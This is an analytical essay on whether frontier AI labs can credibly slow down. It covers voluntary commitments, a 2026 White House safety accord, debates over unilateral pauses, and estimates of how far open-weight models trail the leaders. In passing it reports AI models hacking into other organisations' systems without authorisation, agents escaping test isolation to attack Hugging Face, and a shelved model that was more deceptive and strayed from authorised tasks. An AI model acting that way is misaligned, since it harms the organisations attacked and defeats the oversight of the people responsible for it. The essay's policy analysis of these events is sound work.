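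Altman did attach a visible financial cost to one of OpenAI's statements. He said that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has listed its shares, but only OpenAI decides when its safety decisions are confident enough. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. If that money replaced what a listing would have raised, the delay cost OpenAI much less than it seems. The statement also made no commitment about the speed of OpenAI's research.

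### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safety checks that each company should set up.

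The innermost layer consists of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

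The signatories had reasons to care about hacking. By the time they signed, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, staff saw a problem but couldn't make anyone act on it. An external auditor and a board committee could help, provided the executives don't control what information they receive.

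None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a company could satisfy all of them while speeding up every year. The accord might slow development a little if fixing the problems auditors find takes time. But as Mascellino describes it, the auditor assesses the controls and has no stated power to hold back a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the document created no new regulatory requirements. He also announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration later applied some pressure. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told labs to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

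The companies and the task force first agreed on deadlines for the commitments on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports these details in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as still "nonbinding".

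Dates make a promise easier to check. In January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will be embarrassed in front of the White House. That embarrassment may be a real penalty for firms that sell to the government and need its goodwill, but a rival could not count on it. It would also penalize only a failure to hire an auditor, whom the company chooses and presumably pays.

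Earlier voluntary commitments have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises that the White House had obtained from them, starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average score for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%. The scores rely on what companies had disclosed, so a firm that kept a promise without disclosing it would have lost marks. A rival, however, would have had no better information.

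### The November principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five elements. The law would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep labs from reaching full RSI, and it would pace progress at the frontier. The accord contains neither speed limits nor pacing. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards following this framework, which it hoped "to formalize over time". Anthropic can reverse those steps until it does so.

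In the essay, Amodei argues that voluntary steps can still influence rivals. He says that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint slows a lab down but also helps it attract talented staff, whom it may lose if it breaks its word. However, this is Amodei's account of his own company, and this kind of influence should work best for practices that job applicants can see. A lab's internal rate of research is much harder for them to see than its published policies.

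| Statement | Condition | Who can check | If broken | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects to slow down (June) | Others verifiably slow down | Nobody, until others slow down | Some loss of reputation | Cheap talk |
| Pachocki's shared capability limits (September) | Labs agree on them | Nobody yet | Nothing to break yet | Proposal |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (September) | None | The evaluators | Public loss of trust | Costly signal |
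| Endorsements of pacing (September) | Joint action | Nobody | Some loss of reputation | Cheap talk |
| OpenAI's delayed listing (September) | Until OpenAI is confident about safety | Anyone | Loss of credibility | Weak costly signal |
| The accord's four layers (September) | None | Hired auditors and the White House task force | Political displeasure | Mostly cheap talk, with some checkable steps |
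| Anthropic's first steps towards its principles (November) | None | Depends on the step | Some loss of reputation | Possible costly signal |

No lab in this table has bound itself to slow down. The firmer promises are about inspection, and the statements about speed are either conditional or proposals that would apply to everyone. This record fits the assurance game, in which a sincere lab wants proof about its rivals before it slows down, but it fits the prisoner's dilemma equally well, because a lab that never meant to slow down could have made the same statements.

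### Three criticisms

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has challenged the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. If Anthropic or OpenAI believes the present pace is dangerous, it can slow down without a new law. But a lab that slows down alone may lose its position and gain little time for anyone. Amodei's September plan takes this view, leaving limits on speed to the industry as a whole.

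But the challenge is partly fair for measures that don't depend on rivals. Any lab can admit evaluators now, and can publish exactly how much it would slow down, and on what evidence, if its rivals slowed down too. Anthropic's evaluators and its November steps answer part of the challenge, but neither is a slowdown.

In October 2025, Sacks also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Large companies may welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from a California AI safety law. That is a decent answer about start-ups, because a rule that applies only to large companies is a poor way to hold back small ones.

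It works less well for pacing. A common speed limit would tend to preserve the labs' ranking at the time it started, which would benefit the leaders most. Amodei himself promotes coordinated pacing as a way to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A deal that protects the leaders' position will look like a cartel to everyone behind them.

The rule could still be good for the public. In Gan's model, a common rule keeps the labs in the same order and makes a catastrophe far less likely. A selfish motive may also make a promise more believable, since a lab that profits from an agreement has a reason to stay in it. The charge is a good reason to have someone other than the leading labs write the speed limit, but it is a weak argument against having a limit at all.

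The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic from the other side in November. The nonprofit was behind the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, which is much stricter than pacing.

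Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But in his November essay he calls a pause or stop "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that building AI safely is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently. This is the most drastic promise in either essay and the hardest to check, because it depends entirely on what the company believes.

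### What a law could make binding

Some of the labs' promises already have legal force, though not the ones about speed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which passed in 2025 and which Amodei had defended against the charge of regulatory capture, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer doesn't follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. A company that included its promise to admit evaluators in its framework could therefore face a penalty, as well as damage to its reputation, for breaking it.

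Two large gaps limit the law's ability to hold labs to their promises. First, a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023. Second, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, while OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion from investors in September. The fine would hardly matter to a company of that size if racing brought in even one extra day of sales.

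The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties, which give companies a much better reason to do the required safety work. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. But neither law limits how fast a lab may automate its research, so a lab could comply with both and still race.

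Labs may also have to pay for the harm they cause, whatever they have promised. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. The threat of damages could make racing less profitable, especially for a lab whose agents repeatedly break into other people's computers. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, and fear of such a catastrophe is a main reason for pacing.

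Amodei's five principles would supply the missing limit on speed if Congress turned them into law. The limit would apply to rivals as well as to Anthropic, which removes the main objection to unilateral restraint. Lawmakers would first have to define speed and decide how to measure it, and even METR's estimate for a single lab is imprecise. They would also need a penalty larger than the value of a lead in automated research. A fine based on last year's revenue might be too small to deter a company that expects to be worth several times as much next year, so the power to stop a training run could matter more.

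Such a law looked unlikely when the companies signed the accord. Duball reported that Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much remained to be done. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start, while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

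The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into laws or regulations. That would give the auditors and board committees legal backing, but every lab could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

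## Does it help if one lab slows down alone?

Anthropic thinks stopping alone would do little good. In its June 2026 essay, the company wrote that any lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is" and would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, it also warned that slowing down alone could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept going.

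Some people who fear AI think a lab should stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) named this view "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA, and argued against it in *Against SURA*. As he describes it, SURA holds that a safety-minded lab has a moral duty to stop, but offers no plan for what happens if its rivals race on. He says it makes similar demands of employees and countries.

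### Keeping the lead and spending it late

Alexander sorts the alternatives into two plans, adapted from the work of the AI Futures Project. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. He prefers it, but thinks someone also has to prepare for a world that fails to get one. That is Plan C:

1. Safety-minded labs keep developing AI and stay as far ahead of the others as they can.
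2. On the brink of superintelligence, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They spend the pause on alignment research, with the help of their very capable models. Alexander calls this burning the lead.
4. Just before a less careful lab catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

Careful labs can pause only until their rivals catch up. One lab with a six-month lead can therefore pause for six months, while two labs with a joint lead of two months can pause for only two.

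The labs wait because later models should be much better research assistants. If alignment research goes five times as fast with models close to superintelligence as it does now, a lab could use a two-month lead at that point to do as much research as it would in ten months today. A lab that stops now gets only today's slower research, and may have no lead left when the better models arrive. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time.

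He mainly objects that SURA gives up this fallback, since a lab that has stopped for good has no lead to use up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects much of the post but agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point.

Decker (2026) argues on economic grounds in *Three Points About AI Safety* that only a company with a lead and some market power can take many precautions, because they cost money and take time. If the leaders paused, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would make a pause now premature. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker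 says his views are independent.

Plan C has a serious weakness, however, because it asks labs to stop just when they would gain most from racing on. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a larger gain from cheating makes an agreement harder to keep, and few gains could be larger than being first to superintelligence. The labs would also have to recognise that moment before it passed, and they do not yet have a precise measure of how fast their models are improving.

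The lead may also be too short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use up. Even if research went five times as fast, that would amount to less than five months of work at today's speed. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If that is right, Plan C is risky even if everyone carries it out perfectly.

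In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the whole approach. He argues that Plan C amounts in practice to openly racing for dominance, because in both cases the good side is supposed to accelerate so that it has room to do good before the bad side catches up. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them. "Race ahead if you are the responsible one" is not such a rule, because the people at every lab can believe that they are the responsible ones.

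*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he had said many times he would like everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they may fail to arrange one. This is consistent with his earlier Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter proposes that America and China both pause, while an exasperating opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone.

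Alexander does not want a race for its own sake. But until the last stage, a lab that follows Plan C looks exactly like one that simply wants to win. The difference is that the Plan C lab has promised to stop later.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

On 3 November, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a lone pause. Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defends a limited version in which a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its capability research, either only large training runs or small-scale experiments as well. The lab moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and it resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

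A lab that pauses alone can define the pause in its own terms by naming particular teams and training runs. This is much easier than finding a definition that fits five companies with different structures. The lab can then invite other companies and countries to help adapt and strengthen the definition. This avoids a long negotiation before anyone stops, though the labs would still have to negotiate before they could rely on each other for long.

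Irving's proposal resembles a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who uses it risks one bad round to find out whether the other will cooperate. Similarly, a lab that pauses for eight weeks while its rivals continue loses that time but keeps its place in the industry.

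If Anthropic's lead is really less than a month, it would lose first place before an eight-week pause ended. A shorter pause would give up less of that lead, but rivals would have little time to notice it, check that it is real and decide what to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, even a 5% chance that the rival would follow justified stopping first, but the rival saw the stop immediately.

Moving staff to product work protects the lab's income, and existing models can keep serving customers, so the pause should worry investors less than a full shutdown would. But it also lets some AI progress continue during the pause, because engineers who build better coding agents for customers are also building better agents for AI research. And if only the large training runs stop, researchers can save up improvements from small experiments and use them when training resumes. That helps the lab regain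 its place, but it reduces the time that the pause gains for safety work.

Many people would rather ask labs to promise to pause if others do, which seems easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. Irving disputes that it is always easier. A company that makes the promise has to judge whether the condition has been met from evidence that will be ambiguous and partly a matter of game theory, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

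Suppose Anthropic had promised to slow down whenever OpenAI did, and OpenAI then cancelled a release. Anthropic's executives would have had to decide whether OpenAI was holding back its research or had made a bad model and was working overtime on the next one. They would have had to decide this while their own sales staff wanted a launch date. An unconditional pause needs no such judgement at the start, because the chief executive can just tell the training teams to stop.

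Irving's pause faces the same difficulty at its end, though, because the lab has to judge whether others have followed before it decides whether to resume. While the evidence is unclear, a company that made a conditional promise keeps racing, whereas one that began a limited pause stays stopped until it decides otherwise or reaches a deadline it set in advance. So I think Irving is right that the conditional promise isn't strictly easier, but it does spare a company the risk of being the only one to stop, which is a large part of what companies fear.

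Lifland's group, whose work is the source of Alexander's two plans, recommends something similar between countries. It wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. America would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing.

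### How much would a lone pause have to achieve?

The two sides disagree about the size of a few quantities, and some simple algebra shows which ones matter. Let a be the chance of a global pause if the lab carries on, and let q be the amount by which stopping alone raises that chance. Things go well with probability A if there is a global pause. If there isn't, they go well with probability C when the lab never stopped and S when it did. The overall chances that things go well are:

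carrying on: aA + (1 − a)C

stopping: (a + q)A + (1 − a − q)S

As long as a global pause is the better outcome, stopping is the better choice when

q > (1 − a)(C − S)/(A − S)

The table uses invented numbers, with a at 10% and A at 90%.

| Case | C: never stopped | S: stopped, no global pause | Increase needed in the chance of a global pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab stops for good, and its presence matters a lot | 50% | 40% | 18 points |
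| The lab stops for good, and its presence matters little | 20% | 18% | 2.5 points |
| The lab pauses briefly, and its presence matters a lot | 50% | 48% | About 4 points |

Alexander's case is strong in the first row, because it is hard to believe that one company could raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 28% by closing its research department. The second row applies to someone who thinks Plan C will probably fail whoever leads. There, a small effect on governments or rivals is enough to justify closing. Irving's proposal belongs in the third row. The lab would resume research if nobody followed, so it would lose only part of its lead, and a much smaller effect would justify the pause.

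Under the formula, a lab should also stop if S is higher than C, even if it persuades nobody. S would be higher than C if the lab's presence made the race more dangerous. Mowshowitz expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he says the direction of the effect is unclear.

### Who would lead instead?

Anthropic claims that a lone pause mainly changes which lab is ahead. This is probably right if the pause lasts longer than the lab's lead and its rivals keep going. How bad that would be depends on who takes the lead. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but considers its models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways. CA23 adds that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. All of these benefits could be lost if Anthropic stopped for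 good, but much less would be lost in a pause of a few weeks.

A leading lab also speeds up its rivals. Amodei thinks the leading company is best placed to pull others towards good practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top", but he admits in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the "Race to the Top" means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Yet CA23 infers from his company's behaviour that it is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to use up its lead once it gets there.

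Decker's warning that everyone would take more risks if the leaders paused also needs a qualification. In Gan's model, three labs race harder than two, so if one lab left for good, the other two would have more reason to be careful. That model assumes the labs are equally careful to begin with. If the lab that leaves is much more careful than the others, its departure could still increase the danger. So a lab has to be considerably safer than its rivals before its presence clearly makes up for the competition it adds.

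### What labs have done alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. The company originally promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not provide these safeguards in time, and it made no exception for competition.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it would no longer withhold potentially dangerous models when competitors had nearly caught up with it, Dawn reports. The company said that stopping made no sense while competitors raced ahead. In its revised policy, it argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

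Alexander later made the same argument against SURA, and it may well be correct. But the change also counts against Plan C, which relies on a leading lab to keep its word when a rival is close behind. Under the newer rule, Anthropic might hold back a dangerous model if it had a clear lead, but the rule would require very little of it if rivals were a few weeks behind. The policy also keeps changing. Anthropic lists three new versions that took effect in the ten weeks between 29 April and 8 July.

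Anthropic has still accepted some delays. In October, Amodei said it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Both decisions presumably cost it sales. But a company's own researchers can use a model before customers get it, so a late release doesn't necessarily slow research.

OpenAI has also stopped some of its work on its own. It halted part of its work after the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Around 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Then in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI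 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

These decisions show that OpenAI will give up a launch when its own systems go wrong. They are weaker evidence of whether it would slow down to give the world more time. A selfish company might also shelve a deceptive model, because the model could embarrass customers or lead to lawsuits. And OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the shelved model's planned launch.

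Anthropic went somewhat further on 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to public release that also limits what employees may do with the model. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for a model this capable. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Headlines about a pause, such as Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), refer to general release, and Anthropic has not stopped developing AI.

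It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train future ones. This step is small, but it bears more directly on recursive self-improvement than anything else the labs have done alone. If a new generation would otherwise arrive every sixteen weeks, a two-week wait would stretch the cycle to eighteen weeks at most, slowing progress by about a ninth. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models keep working during the wait.

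### Did any rival slow down?

No rival is known to have slowed its research in response to any of these steps. OpenAI's setback may have given Anthropic room to slow down, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have done so. It released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, six weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved its model, and METR's assessment found that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

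In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its own stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It did not cite anything Anthropic had done as a reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier. OpenAI may not act on this, and by 5 December it had had only five days to respond to Anthropic's latest delay.

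There is better evidence that rivals copy safety practices. Since committing to embedded evaluators on 12 September, Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Seventeen days after the commitment, six companies signed the White House accord, which Amodei says called for similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the White House was also pressing the companies, and several of them had just seen their models break into systems without authorization. Bringing in an outside assessor is also a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than a month without training.

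None of this properly tests Irving's proposal, because no frontier lab has stopped its capability research, invited the others to join and waited for their response. The labs that held models back were mostly fixing their own products, and they didn't tell rivals what they would have to do for the delay to continue. CyberScoop reports that Amodei meant the November delay to encourage other companies to call for a larger halt, but also that Anthropic will not stand by while competitors pass it.

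Anthropic will soon have a chance to be more specific. In an October roadmap, it planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It will also decide that month whether to extend the delay. If the framework specified which research Anthropic would stop, for how long, and what rivals would have to do for the pause to continue, those rivals would have their first definite offer to accept or refuse.

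## How much time is gained if the trailing labs stay out?

If the leading labs slowed down together and the others refused, the slowdown would hold back the best models only until one of the others overtook the leaders. The time gained depends on how far behind the fastest of the other labs is, and on how much of its progress comes from the leaders.

### Why slowing less doesn't gain more

Some simplified arithmetic illustrates the problem. Measure capability in months of progress at the leaders' normal speed, so that in an ordinary month they gain one month's worth. They are g months ahead of the fastest outsider, which moves at the same normal speed. Now the leaders slow to a fraction f of that speed, where f is 0 for a full stop and ½ for half speed. The gap shrinks by 1 − f each month, so the outsider catches up after

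time until caught = g/(1 − f)

In each of those months the leaders also forgo 1 − f months' worth of progress. By the time the outsider draws level, the frontier is late by

delay = (1 − f) × g/(1 − f) = g

The time gained doesn't depend on how much the leaders slow down. If they have a three-month lead and stop completely, they stay in first place for three months. At half speed they stay ahead for six months, but they make three months of progress in that time. At 90% of normal speed they stay ahead for thirty months and make twenty-seven months of progress. In every case the frontier ends up three months behind where it would have been, and from then on the outsider moves it forward at normal speed.

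If the leaders did not hold back, the outsider would reach each level of capability g months after them. If nothing the leaders do affects the outsider, it will still reach each level on the same date, so the leaders can delay the frontier by at most g months.

The choice of speed still matters because a full stop gives safety researchers three months with today's models, while half speed gives them six months with models that keep improving. This difference bears on the debate over when a lab should use up its lead. Either way, a three-month delay is far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

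### Outsiders that depend on the leaders

The assumption that outsiders would carry on at full speed is too pessimistic, because they learn a lot from the leaders. Let k be the share of an outsider's progress that is its own, and suppose that the rest shrinks in proportion as the leaders slow down. The outsider's speed is then

k + (1 − k)f

The gap now closes by only k(1 − f) each month, so catching up takes longer and the delay becomes

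delay = g/k

If g is 3 months and k is one half, the delay is six months whether the leaders stop or slow to half speed. If they stop, the outsider drops to half speed and takes six months to make up three months of progress. If they slow to half speed, the outsider drops to three-quarters speed and catches them after a year, in which they make six months of progress. If the leaders stay slow after that, the delay keeps growing, because the lab now in front has less to borrow.

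Cotra's example, in which computing power and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, gives a rough value for k. An outsider that bought its own chips but took every algorithm from the leaders would have a k of one half. If it invented half of its algorithms itself, k would be three quarters, and leaders who were three months ahead would gain four months.

Published methods make followers more dependent on the labs they follow, since a lab can use an idea without having run the failed experiments behind it. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, wrote that the lab had scaled up known methods and come close to Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. DeepSeek, which released its R1 model earlier, had been unusually quick to switch to reasoning models. Both labs were very good at following, but these cases are weak evidence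 of how fast they would go with nobody to follow. Moonshot does have ideas of its own. In its experiments, a model with one of its design changes matched a standard model while using 20% less training compute.

Followers can also train on the answers of a stronger model, a practice called distillation. This should help less as the follower approaches the best model it can query. Staff hired from the leading labs bring unpublished knowledge, such as which promising experiments failed, but they can only pass on what those labs had learned by the time they left.

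An outsider with plenty of chips has a higher k, because it can scale up its models and test its own ideas whatever the leaders do. Google and Meta have large computing budgets and research staffs, so their k is probably close to 1. A smaller lab that relies on published methods should have a lower k.

Some advantages are hard for followers to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. That would increase g without lowering k, because a follower that never had access to the feedback would lose nothing when the leaders slowed down.

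The formula somewhat overestimates the delay because it assumes that followers stop benefiting from the leaders' work as soon as the leaders stop. Followers could keep studying the models and papers the leaders had already released. In the extreme case, an outsider would lose no speed until it caught up. With g at 3 and k at one half, a year-long stop by the leaders would then delay the frontier by seven and a half months, instead of the formula's nine. Nobody has measured k directly, and doing so would be hard unless the leaders slowed down.

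### How far behind are the other labs?

There are many more estimates of g. Most compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on their makers' computers. The gap between the two is a useful stand-in for the gap between trailing labs and leaders, because the strongest closed models come from the leaders and many trailing labs release their weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was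 177 days behind. The leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines several tests into a cybersecurity index, on which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), had the top open-weight score. It was 6–7 months behind the leaders, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the leaders had reached 171. They advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

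Two other comparisons give slightly shorter gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own. They found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this.

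For the main labs, the best general comparison is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top two scores in November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 came out around 1 September, so Google was about six weeks behind Anthropic. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which may have changed the gap.

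Meta was also close. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full model scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October. That was level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Neither Claude model was among the leaders on 2 September, when an earlier Meta model ranked third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). So Meta was probably no more than six weeks behind when Muse Wonder Full came out.

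The figure for xAI is older and rougher. In spring 2026, its Grok 4.20 scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 160. The top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so xAI was about five months behind. The gap may have grown or shrunk since then.

| Lab | Model | Months behind | Measure | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | Epoch Capabilities Index | November 2026 |
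| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | About 1.5 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Release in October |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Probably 1.5 at most | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Release in October |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | About 5 | Epoch Capabilities Index, converted from points | Spring 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 | AISI's cybersecurity tests | Release in 2026 |
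| Amazon | Ergo | 6 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 |

The rows use different tests and dates, so the table is only a rough ranking. DeepSeek and Zhipu might move up or down on a test of general ability.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag disagree partly because they measure it at different times. AISI counts up to a model's release, whereas Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 describes the position some weeks after release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed.

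The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on the public ones but 8–10 months on the private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its Intelligence Index in October so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

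Even within the new index, the gap depends on the subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model, 67%, on one test of agents that use a computer's command line. But it scores only 37% on a set of difficult academic questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The leaders' strengths are also uneven. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering. An agreement on automated research would need to be based on the gap in research ability, which a general index can misstate.

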